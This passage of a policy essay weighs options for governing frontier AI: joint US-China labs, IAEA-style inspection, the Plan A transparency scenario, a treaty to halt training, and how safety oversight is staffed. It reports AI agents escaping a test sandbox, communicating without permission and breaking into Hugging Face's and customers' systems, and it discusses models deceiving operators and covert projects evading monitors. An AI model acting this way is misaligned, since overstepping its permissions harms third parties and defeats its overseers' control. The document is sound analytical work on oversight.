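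The paperwork is useful evidence, but China would still have to decide whether to believe it. British or Dutch officials who confirmed an American report would be allies of the country under suspicion, with access to the same powerful models and a reason to protect that access. They might also know less than they thought, because Belfield would put the computers in the United States and have American security services guard them. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists but had no part in its decisions, and that the United States denied them the bomb after the war. Allies are better witnesses when they have enough power to demand answers, and Belfield's plan gives them little power.

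Another difficulty is that the lab would have to withstand spies from the most capable states, which could mean windowless rooms, no personal devices and staff chosen by citizenship. Such security measures are meant to keep out people like a Chinese inspector. Belfield hopes that remote cryptographic checks on the lab's computers would let outsiders verify some facts without entering.

Brundage would make openness part of the lab's design. Once the weights were safe from theft, scientists around the world could study the lab's best models on site or through controlled network access. With strong whistleblower protection, employees would quickly contradict the lab's leaders if they knew a claim was false. Brundage wants to divide technical secrets among teams to limit the damage from a leak, but admits that too much division might make it impossible to earn outsiders' trust. Experiments run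 by foreign scientists would give China much better evidence than a redacted report, although the scientists would still have to know that they were testing the same model the allies were using.

### A lab without either superpower

Some researchers would leave out the United States as well as China. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues call for what they term AI bridge powers to build frontier models together. These countries have good researchers, data and computers, but too few of each to stay at the frontier alone. If they buy American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data or cut them off, but without it their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

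The partnership would have a few main sites, and member countries would share costs and licensing rights according to what each contributed. Appointed managers would run it with some independence from the member governments, to avoid slow negotiations over every decision. It would compete partly on reliability, since hospitals, banks and governments need AI they can trust.

The partnership faces a severe shortage of compute. In October 2025, the known large clusters in the United States had computing capacity equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100s, against 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware and electricity for one leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, when a leading cluster will cost over $20 billion. They think five planned European data centres, each with at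 least 100,000 AI chips, could keep the partnership competitive if it also found cheaper methods. Most of those chips would be American, so the US government could still obstruct the project.

They are more optimistic about recruiting people, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes researchers born elsewhere who now work in California, and persuading them to move would be expensive.

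Europe has since taken a small step in this direction. On 2 December, the French presidency announced a public-private venture for AI research in a press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), seven countries back the non-profit lab, which combines public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. Abecassis and colleagues project that one leading training run will cost $2.8 billion that year, which a billion euros would not cover.

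A successful lab of this kind could help with verification, although Abecassis and colleagues want it to give its members independence and do not propose inspections by either superpower. Its scientists would have built frontier models, so they would have the practical knowledge that the 1946 consultants thought inspectors lacked, and they would work for neither Washington nor Beijing. China would probably trust Germans or Japanese more than Americans, even if it did not regard them as neutral. The lab could also let both superpowers inspect it, which would show whether such inspections worked before anyone had to try them on an American project.

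### What a rival outside the lab would fear

A rival inspecting an allied lab would need a better chance of catching concealment than a partner in a shared lab would, but it would have less access. Unlike partners who share every model, the allies could gain a large military advantage over China by hiding a bad test result or a new ability. China would have no scientists on the project, so it would have to rely on whatever visits and records the allies allowed.

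A lead over rivals is supposed to make the lab careful, but it would also make the lab more threatening to them. Forethought wants a decisive lead, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, but the model leaves out what the losing side might do to stop the winner. In Belfield's view, a state that cannot win can either accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten escalation, from sanctions and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Belfield thinks allied involvement would make the lab less alarming than a purely American one, but admits that adversaries could still feel threatened.

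Inspections might persuade China that the allies' AI was well tested and under firm control. They would do less to ease China's fear that the people controlling the AI would use it against China. A powerful system that reliably obeyed the US government could look more dangerous to Chinese leaders than one that often failed.

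## The cases for doing without a joint lab

The plans for a shared lab and for an allied lab both assume that a single institution should build the most advanced AI. Many people who worry about the same race reject that assumption. Some would leave development to national companies and let rival governments inspect them. Others would stop frontier development everywhere until scientists know how to make it safe. President Trump sees no reason for inspections or a halt while the United States is ahead.

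### Inspecting labs where they stand

The usual model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. States keep their own reactors, and the agency's inspectors visit the sites. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools.

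A state begins by declaring what it has. For each facility, it lists the type, quantity, form and location of all nuclear material, along with any changes since its last report. The agency then draws up a material balance, which works like a bank statement:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 82 kg, then 8 kg is missing, about as much as the agency thinks a state would need for one bomb. A shortfall is harder to interpret at a plant that handles several tonnes a year, because a 1% measurement error there amounts to several bombs' worth.

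Analysts compare the declaration and the inspectors' measurements with outside information, such as news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and anything other states volunteer. About once a year they decide whether the state is meeting its obligations. Krawec thinks the agency works because these sources overlap. A government that lies in its declaration also has to fool the inspectors and keep its own scientists and suppliers from giving it away.

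This kind of accounting works better for AI chips than for plutonium, because inspectors can count chips exactly and a chip can be in only one building at a time. But inspectors could not learn from even a perfect count what the chips had computed or whether someone had copied a model.

Krawec discusses three of the tools at length and rates how feasible an AI version of each would be. Krawec gives the highest rating to a public database modelled on the agency's Open Source Information System, which gathers news, papers, photographs and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments, and researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. AI companies already publish system cards, which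 describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, and public pressure might persuade them to add incident reports and detailed results from attempts to make the model misbehave. Compulsory inventories of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in each data centre get a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand them.

These ratings mostly reflect how easy each method would be to start. For two hostile governments, the order of usefulness is almost the reverse. The easiest evidence to collect is whatever a rival has published or failed to hide, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies presumably collect it already. A voluntary report omits whatever the company prefers not to disclose. A compulsory inventory could expose a government that had lied about its hardware, if inspectors could enter and count it. A treaty between the two states that created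 a body to collect inventories would remove Krawec's main reason for the low rating.

The IAEA's experience is a poor guide to whether the United States and China would sign an agreement to inspect AI labs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts both countries, as recognised nuclear powers, from the compulsory inspections it imposes on other members. They choose which civilian sites to open, and the agency does not check their weapons programmes. Washington and Moscow sent their own inspectors to each other's missile bases instead of relying on an international agency. The most detailed plan for inspecting AI labs would also have each country send its own inspectors.

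### Plan A: open research and mutual monitoring

The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A.

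The plan described in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* begins with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops training new models, though companies can keep running the ones they have. Rival states install monitoring devices in each other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules called Total Research Transparency, which require frontier companies to publish their algorithms, training methods and safety techniques, but data centres that serve customers stay private.

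Under this plan, many companies in several countries would keep developing AI. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. AI capabilities would pause for some years at the level of the best human experts, while huge numbers of AI systems worked on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. If they failed to solve it, the pause could continue indefinitely. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, which would let each country take its time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

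Kokotajlo expects monitoring to be affordable. About 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and might add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. If the deal collapsed, each side could disable or destroy the other's newest facilities.

Kokotajlo also prefers many companies to a single project because a monopoly, or a small group of dominant companies, would give a few chief executives or one president control of a large workforce of expert AIs. They could choose the systems' values in secret, and a slight bias in a popular chatbot might swing an election without anyone noticing. Superintelligence would also be extremely useful to a president against opponents at home, whereas nuclear weapons are of little use for that purpose. Under Plan A, competing companies would reach about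 the same level, and anyone could look up how each had trained its models.

This objection applies to most of the joint labs proposed so far. MAGIC would be a complete monopoly, and OpenSeek would aim to be better than everyone else. Two governments that shared a lab could restrain each other, and Goldstein and Salib's separate national versions would let each country choose its own values. These arrangements protect the governments from each other, but they would do little for citizens whose government had agreed with its rival to keep the best AI for themselves.

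Publishing the research would also let outsiders check it. A partner in a joint lab depends on the scientists it sends there, who may be few and may see only one part of the work. If the methods are public, a university in Brazil can find a flaw in a safety technique and announce it. But publishing a method doesn't show that the company followed it in the actual training run, and hardly any university could afford to repeat the run to find out.

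Plan A also looks risky under the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, two equally matched hostile teams take no safety precautions once they know each other's capabilities. Plan A aims to bring companies close to equality by publishing the research and letting the laggards catch up. Safety would then depend on the limits governments have agreed on the pace of development. If those limits failed, the companies would be in a very close race, whereas a lab with a true monopoly would still have no competitors.

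Openness carries another risk. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might discover and publish a method so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, where no data-centre inspector would find it. Plan A includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but it does not stop researchers from sharing them. The reader proposed restricting publication and permanently stationing Chinese officials and scientists in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader asked what would happen once both governments had learned such a method through their people in the labs, since either could then run it in secret. A joint lab would have the same problem, because each partner would take home much of the knowledge it needed for a covert project.

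The scenario puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%, and he calls the plan Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He defends it only because the alternatives look worse.

### Halting before superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, and considers even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

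Their premise is that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. Engineers cannot read a model's weights well enough to predict what it will do in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that developers were failing at much easier problems. Users could still get models to give answers that developers had tried to prevent, and models sometimes gave deceptive answers or scored well without doing the task. People can survive such failures and learn from them, but a superintelligent system with the wrong goals might take control permanently.

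If this is right, a joint lab that both develops and monitors frontier systems is already going too fast. Its inspectors could report every result honestly and still lack a test that would reveal the danger.

A small change to the race model shows how much this premise matters. Suppose no team knows how to raise its safety above 0.5, the level two hostile teams choose anyway. A single team would then face the same 50% risk as the two rivals, so merging them would not reduce the risk. Merging five hostile teams would still cut the risk from 80% to 50%, but the only way to remove it would be not to build the system.

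The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council and press other countries to join. Its main limits apply to the compute used in a single training run. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would need at 40% of full speed.

| Compute used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
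| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden | More than 5 years |

The treaty would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some university departments and small companies as well as large companies. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

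This treaty has the same upper limit as MAGIC, which exempts its own lab, but allows no exemptions. The limit is low compared with existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the limit. Companies could keep using current models if the models were safe, but could not train successors with that much compute.

A limit on compute would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as developers find better methods. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP now would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in 18 days without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut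 the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

The treaty would therefore ban research aimed at more capable general AI, along with research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue. To detect violations, governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

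The ban on research is still the weakest part of the plan. Making plutonium takes a reactor, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test a small version on a few chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but defend the ban as the only way to stop progress, since better algorithms would keep advancing AI even if compute were limited.

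Other parts of a halt would be easier to verify than a joint lab's safety reports. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on what the tests mean before they could believe those reports, but under a halt they would mainly have to establish that nobody is training a large model. The uranium monopoly proposed in 1946 had the same advantage. The treaty's inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use, because the same chips are used for both.

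But a halt would make a covert project more dangerous. Suppose one state secretly gathered the 1% of AI compute that Kokotajlo places outside large data centres. The project would need about eight years for a training run that the other 99% could finish in a month. If the declared labs continued to develop, as they would under Plan A, they would probably be far ahead by then. During a long halt, the declared labs would make no progress, and the covert project would overtake them. If its researchers made their methods three times as efficient each year, the training run would take only about two years. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between accepting the risk of such a project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

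The two camps also disagree about whether AI can help to solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do it in a decade and relies on AI systems to speed up the work. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to help might not be trustworthy or even controllable, and more capable ones, which might solve the problem faster, would be more dangerous to build. They also oppose waiting for clearer evidence before halting, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability. The camps are closer than these objections suggest, since the AI Futures Project includes a much longer halt in its scenario as Plan S and considers it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

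Scher and colleagues acknowledge that with a halt the world would lose useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and governments would gain new ways to monitor researchers that an authoritarian leader could abuse. They reply that the present race is more dangerous to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. The treaty would also end the American lead in AI. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

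### Keeping the American lead

President Trump wants to protect that lead. By 13 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, he was saying that he did not want to give up the American edge, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 26 September, after the visit, he came close to ruling out a joint lab. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

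Three days later, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. At the start of October, he instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His position had changed little by the Shenzhen meeting in November, where he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

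A government has a serious argument for keeping its best models to itself. It can still decide to share them later, but once it has handed over the weights and methods, it cannot get them back if its rival turns hostile. Keeping its lead also brings military security and export revenue, and gives it something to trade for concessions, including on safety. A developer that is six months ahead can spend a few of those months fixing a dangerous model, as a joint lab is supposed to do, without giving foreign staff access.

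People can hold this view and still take the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues cite 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as proposals to race ahead while slowing opponents down. KSL reported that Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could threaten all of humanity.

Keeping a lead also seems to require much less verification. American officials would only have to check companies on their own soil, where they can pass and enforce laws. They would not have to believe a Chinese safety report or persuade Beijing to believe an American one. So far, American officials have asked little of these companies. An executive order that Trump signed in June invites, but does not require, developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them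 to trusted partners. House Speaker Mike Johnson has opposed heavy regulation, arguing that it would make the United States lose the race to China.

However, a policy of staying ahead depends on knowing the size of the lead. Trump says it is large, while Scher and colleagues estimated it at about six months. A government that believed it was two years ahead might spend a year on safety and find that it had fallen behind. To avoid this, American officials would need reliable knowledge of Chinese laboratories, including any that China hides. A joint lab also faces the problem of covert projects, but without one, American officials would have to solve it with no right to inspect.

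A lead is also most valuable as a bargaining chip while it lasts. If the United States refuses to bargain and China catches up anyway, Washington will have received nothing for its lead. The 1946 consultants reasoned similarly about the American atomic monopoly.

A lead also does not protect a country from its own AI. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into customers' systems without being instructed to. Trump has called fears of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax", but in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. The argument for a national lead depends on the leading companies being able to control what they build, and if MIRI is right about alignment, the country in the lead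 would only reach disaster first.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, identifies a real weakness in the plans for cooperation. A shared fear of catastrophe does not settle who will be more powerful afterwards. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a position near the frontier. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But if the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

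The same objection is stronger against OpenSeek, which would give China the best models and about half of the two countries' inference compute. It is somewhat weaker against a halt, because China would receive no new technology, although the United States would have to stop extending its lead.

### What each camp could use a joint lab for

MIRI's researchers would accept a joint lab that developed frontier systems, but only at the end of the halt they propose. Scher and colleagues list "the creation of a globally-monitored AI development project" that proceeds with due caution among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. They would also want years of successful alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong government controls on misuse.

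A joint lab could open earlier, during the halt, if it trained nothing above the limit. American and Chinese scientists could look for signs of deception in existing models and develop the tamper-resistant chip controls the treaty's members would need. They would then have worked together for years before anyone asked them to build something dangerous. The lab's managers would have to watch the research closely, because the treaty would forbid any safety work that also made models more capable.

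Under Plan A, a joint lab could be one developer among many, as long as it published its research and did not become a monopoly. It might be more useful for developing the monitoring devices. China would hesitate to install an American-designed device in its data centres because it might be used for spying, and the United States would hesitate to trust readings from a device designed only by Chinese engineers. If engineers from both countries designed and tested it together, each government would have people who knew what was inside. Krawec has suggested a global research initiative on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. If it became a new organisation, Krawec would want it to promote collaboration between the United States and China in particular.

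Supporters of a national lead would accept the least cooperation. Trump objects to any lab that would help Chinese companies catch up, which rules out joint development and probably most sharing of methods. A small institute that agreed on what counts as an AI incident, or designed tests for loss of control, would give away much less and fit the talks his administration has already accepted. Even then, sharing a frontier model's test results would reveal something about what it could do.

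## Can a lab that builds AI also oversee its own safety?

The people who build a frontier system know the most about it, but they also have the most reason to judge it favorably. The 1946 consultants prioritized that knowledge and combined development with monitoring, whereas CIGI's treaty would separate the two.

Supporters of self-monitoring have an extra argument when rivals own the lab. American and Chinese staff would each be glad to catch the other side cutting corners, so nobody would have to rely on anyone's good character. Forethought makes this argument about its allied project, where each country would fear disempowerment by the others, although it is concerned with a seizure of power rather than a bad test result. Critics reply that people excuse the risks of what they have built. On this view, an American and a Chinese scientist who have worked towards the same deadline for two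 years may have more in common with each other than with an inspector from either country.

### When rivals would keep quiet together

Each side of this debate is right about some cases. Staff at a joint lab would have a strong reason to look for and report anything that benefits the other partner at their own country's expense. For example, Chinese staff would want to tell Beijing if American engineers left a hidden weakness in the Chinese version of a model, or if the host let someone copy the weights.

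Suppose a test shows that the common base model sometimes deceives its operators, and that a repair would take six months. Both governments want the model now, and neither would gain an advantage over the other by complaining about the fault. The shared risk would restrain them somewhat, but the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people, so most victims of a global disaster would live in countries with no say in the lab.

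Cold War rivals sometimes kept each other's embarrassing secrets. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals. The CIA learned of an accident there within a few years but said nothing publicly, and the story became widely known only after Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, wrote about it in 1976. American critics of nuclear power suspected that the CIA had wanted to spare the American industry. It may have been protecting its sources, but either way the public did not benefit from what the CIA knew.

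Opposed interests also cause trouble, because a partner that wanted to delay the other's version could call a harmless result dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) raises a similar worry about staff who might sabotage a project while claiming to be concerned about safety. A rival's complaint therefore needs evidence that somebody else can examine.

A hypothetical example shows how much the partners' motives matter. Suppose staff from each partner independently have a 60% chance of finding a hidden fault. If both teams report whatever they find, the chance that at least one reports the fault is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. By the calculation used earlier for cheating, that would deter a state whose gain from concealment was up to about five times its loss from exposure.

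Now suppose both governments want the model released, and each team passes on only one finding in ten. Each team then has a 6% chance of reporting the fault, and the chance that at least one of them reports it is 12%. An outside agency with poorer access might have only a 30% chance of finding the fault, but if it always reported what it found, it would be more likely to report the fault than the two teams combined. With all three, the chance would be 38%.

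Even the 84% is optimistic, because it assumes that the two teams miss faults independently. If they use the same tests and miss the same faults, the second team adds nothing and the figure falls to 60%. Scientists who train together and share methods, as Goldstein and Salib want, would probably come to miss many of the same faults.

### Four ways to appoint the checkers

A joint lab could use any of four arrangements, or several at once. The table gives the usual form of each.

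| Arrangement | Who appoints the checkers | Who pays them | What they may see | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | The lab's managers | The lab | Nearly everything | The lab's managers |
| Inspectorate inside the lab | The partners jointly | The partners, from a separate budget | Everything, by right | A council of the partners |
| Outside agency with access | Its own governing body | Its members or donors | Whatever the access agreement covers | Its governing body, and perhaps the public |
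| Each partner's resident staff | Each government separately | That government | Whatever the partners have agreed | Their own capital |

An in-house team knows the system best and can act fastest, but its managers can overrule it, reassign its staff or ignore its warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to correct this in a plan for a project run by the US government alone. The plan keeps the in-house safety researchers and adds several bodies that do not answer to them.

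A civilian board of technical experts sits at the top, and its decisions bind the project. The project's technical staff must present the board with a safety case before the project trains a large new model, uses it internally or gives it wider access to computers and data. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that step. The burden of proof is on the builders, so an inconclusive test counts against going ahead.

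Below the board, an audit team checks whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. A separate risk-monitoring team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse does not give this job to the people who manage the risks because they have to weigh danger against other goals, and their preference for going ahead can bias their estimates. In 1983 the US National Research Council drew the same distinction between estimating and managing risk for hazardous chemicals, but it did not recommend separate staffs because it feared they would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify the separation and suggests weekly meetings so that the teams keep sharing information.

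The plan also lets junior staff bypass their managers to raise technical objections. Under a procedure borrowed from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, would review the objection. The complainant could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and could appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that officials have sometimes retaliated against users of such channels despite formal bans, and that nobody has tested whether existing US whistleblower laws cover them.

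Much of this would suit a joint lab, but the plan relies on Congress to give the board its legal authority. It also proposes a special inspector general, an independent auditor for a single programme. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can read the reports within 60 days, with classified material removed. A joint lab would have no legislature above it, so its inspectorate would report to the same two governments that were waiting for the model. US whistleblower laws would not protect a Chinese engineer whose complaint had angered Beijing.

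Choosing inspectors is also difficult. If both governments must approve every inspector, each can reject the candidates it finds too strict, which may leave only the least demanding ones. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from the same political party. A joint lab could similarly prevent either partner from holding a majority of seats on its oversight board and give the remaining seats to experts from other countries, chosen by someone other than the two partners.

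Resident staff would not need joint approval, because each government would choose its own. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They move inspectors on after at most seven years, partly to keep them from growing too friendly with the people they inspect. A Chinese resident inspector in an American data centre could ask questions every day and notice when a colleague stopped answering. But the inspector would report to Beijing, where officials could bury the report if they wanted the model as much as Washington did.

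An outside agency is the best protection against the partners agreeing to hide safety problems, provided that other countries help run it and it can publish its findings. It is less effective against cheating by one partner, because it has less access than a co-owner does. Even the IAEA depends on the access its agreements allow.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues draw on pathogen laboratories with the highest safety rating, Biosafety Level 4. Each laboratory's local safety committee resembles an in-house safety team, and in many countries a national regulator also inspects from outside. In the United States, the regulators have their own conflict of interest. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and an Agriculture Department agency inspect laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, but the CDC and the Agriculture Department also run some of these laboratories. To reduce the conflict,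 the agriculture agency has led inspections of the CDC's laboratories.

International oversight is more limited, and no international body has a general right to inspect these laboratories. Basic facts about their work are so hard to find that researchers have set out to collect them for the public in a mapping project described by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Smallpox is the encouraging exception. By international agreement, only two laboratories may keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, and World Health Organization teams regularly inspect safety and security at both. Two rival states thus let the same outside agency into some of their most sensitive laboratories. But the inspections cover only declared stocks, so they could not have revealed the forgotten vials of smallpox that a scientist found in a government storeroom near Washington in 2014.

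### Reactors, colliders and missing notebooks

In 1954 Congress asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to help create a civilian nuclear power industry and also to license its reactors. The commission tried to do both for 20 years. It put its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961, but the same five commissioners still supervised both promotion and regulation.

In the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission had scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory update an older estimate of the worst possible reactor accident. They found that such an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The commission did not publish the study, and the papers emerged only in 1973, after critics demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act. By then the commission was facing criticism over emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to keep a reactor from melting if it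 loses its normal coolant. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories admitted under questioning that they doubted the systems would work as the commission assumed.

The commission's experts had the right knowledge, as the 1946 consultants would have predicted. The public learned what the experts knew because outsiders could demand documents and question witnesses. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This only partly solved the problem, because many of the staff moved to the new agency. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old commission's attitude of promoting nuclear power had survived there.

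The successor agency is also a useful guide to staffing and funding. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it has nearly 3,000 employees for 54 power plants, or about 55 for each plant. It recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but this gives them little influence because they cannot withhold payment or switch to a more lenient inspector.

This history applies when everyone in charge wants to go ahead. It is less informative about rivals, because the commission served one government. A Soviet engineer on its staff might have leaked the Brookhaven study to embarrass Washington, or might have kept quiet because the Soviet Union had its own nuclear accident to hide, at Kyshtym.

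CERN had no comparable history of suppressing studies when it reviewed the risks of its Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared that the collider might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. A CERN review in 2003 dismissed the black holes partly because theory predicts that they would evaporate at once, but nobody has observed such evaporation. A second review, in 2008, added an argument that did not depend on evaporation. Dense stars have survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's protons.

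Four of the five scientists who wrote the 2008 review worked for CERN, and few people outside particle physics could have done so. A committee of scientists that advises CERN's council then endorsed its conclusions. CERN published everything, so any physicist with doubts could check the reasoning.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a different objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They did not argue that the collider was dangerous. Their point was that a safety review gives the chance of disaster if its argument is correct, whereas the public needs to know the chance of disaster overall:

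P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose reviewers estimate the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument contains a serious error, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the risk of disaster from such an error is one in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the reviewers are wrong. More calculations by the same reviewers would hardly change it, but a second team would help if it started from different assumptions.

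This is a reason for a joint lab not to rely on one set of experts, however honest they are. It also limits what inspectors can claim in any report. Physicists could at least compare the collider with natural collisions that had been happening for billions of years, but frontier AI has no comparable record. If inspectors think their tests have a 5% chance of missing something serious, they cannot honestly report a one in 10,000 risk of disaster unless they can show that a missed fault would rarely lead to one.

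In China, the US government faced a problem that neither case involved, a foreign partner that refused to hand over records. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded research on bat coronaviruses through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed roughly $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In January 2023 the inspector general of the US health department reported that NIH and EcoHealth had not monitored the work effectively. EcoHealth had submitted one progress report almost two years late. When NIH later asked for laboratory notebooks and electronic files from Wuhan, EcoHealth forwarded the request, but the institute did not supply them.

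The missing notebooks show that a contractual right to see records is of little use when the records are in another country and the person asking has no colleague in the building. How the COVID-19 pandemic began is a separate question. In September 2023 the US health department barred the institute from American government funding for ten years. Losing such modest sums was a small penalty for a large Chinese institute, and NIH still did not have the notebooks.

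An official based in the Wuhan laboratory could have read the notebooks as scientists wrote them. A joint lab could go further by giving each partner a copy of every record as soon as staff made it, so nobody would have to request it after a dispute began. The inspector general's office did well to publicly criticise NIH, an agency in its own department, which an auditor employed by NIH might have hesitated to do. But the office's authority covered only the American side of the grant.

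### What AI companies missed in their own files

AI companies already run in-house safety teams, and in 2026 two of the most capable disclosed serious lapses. In July, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No employee had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen in late May that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those findings were and let the tests resume.

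OpenAI had tools that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because engineers improved the monitors after studying the incident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

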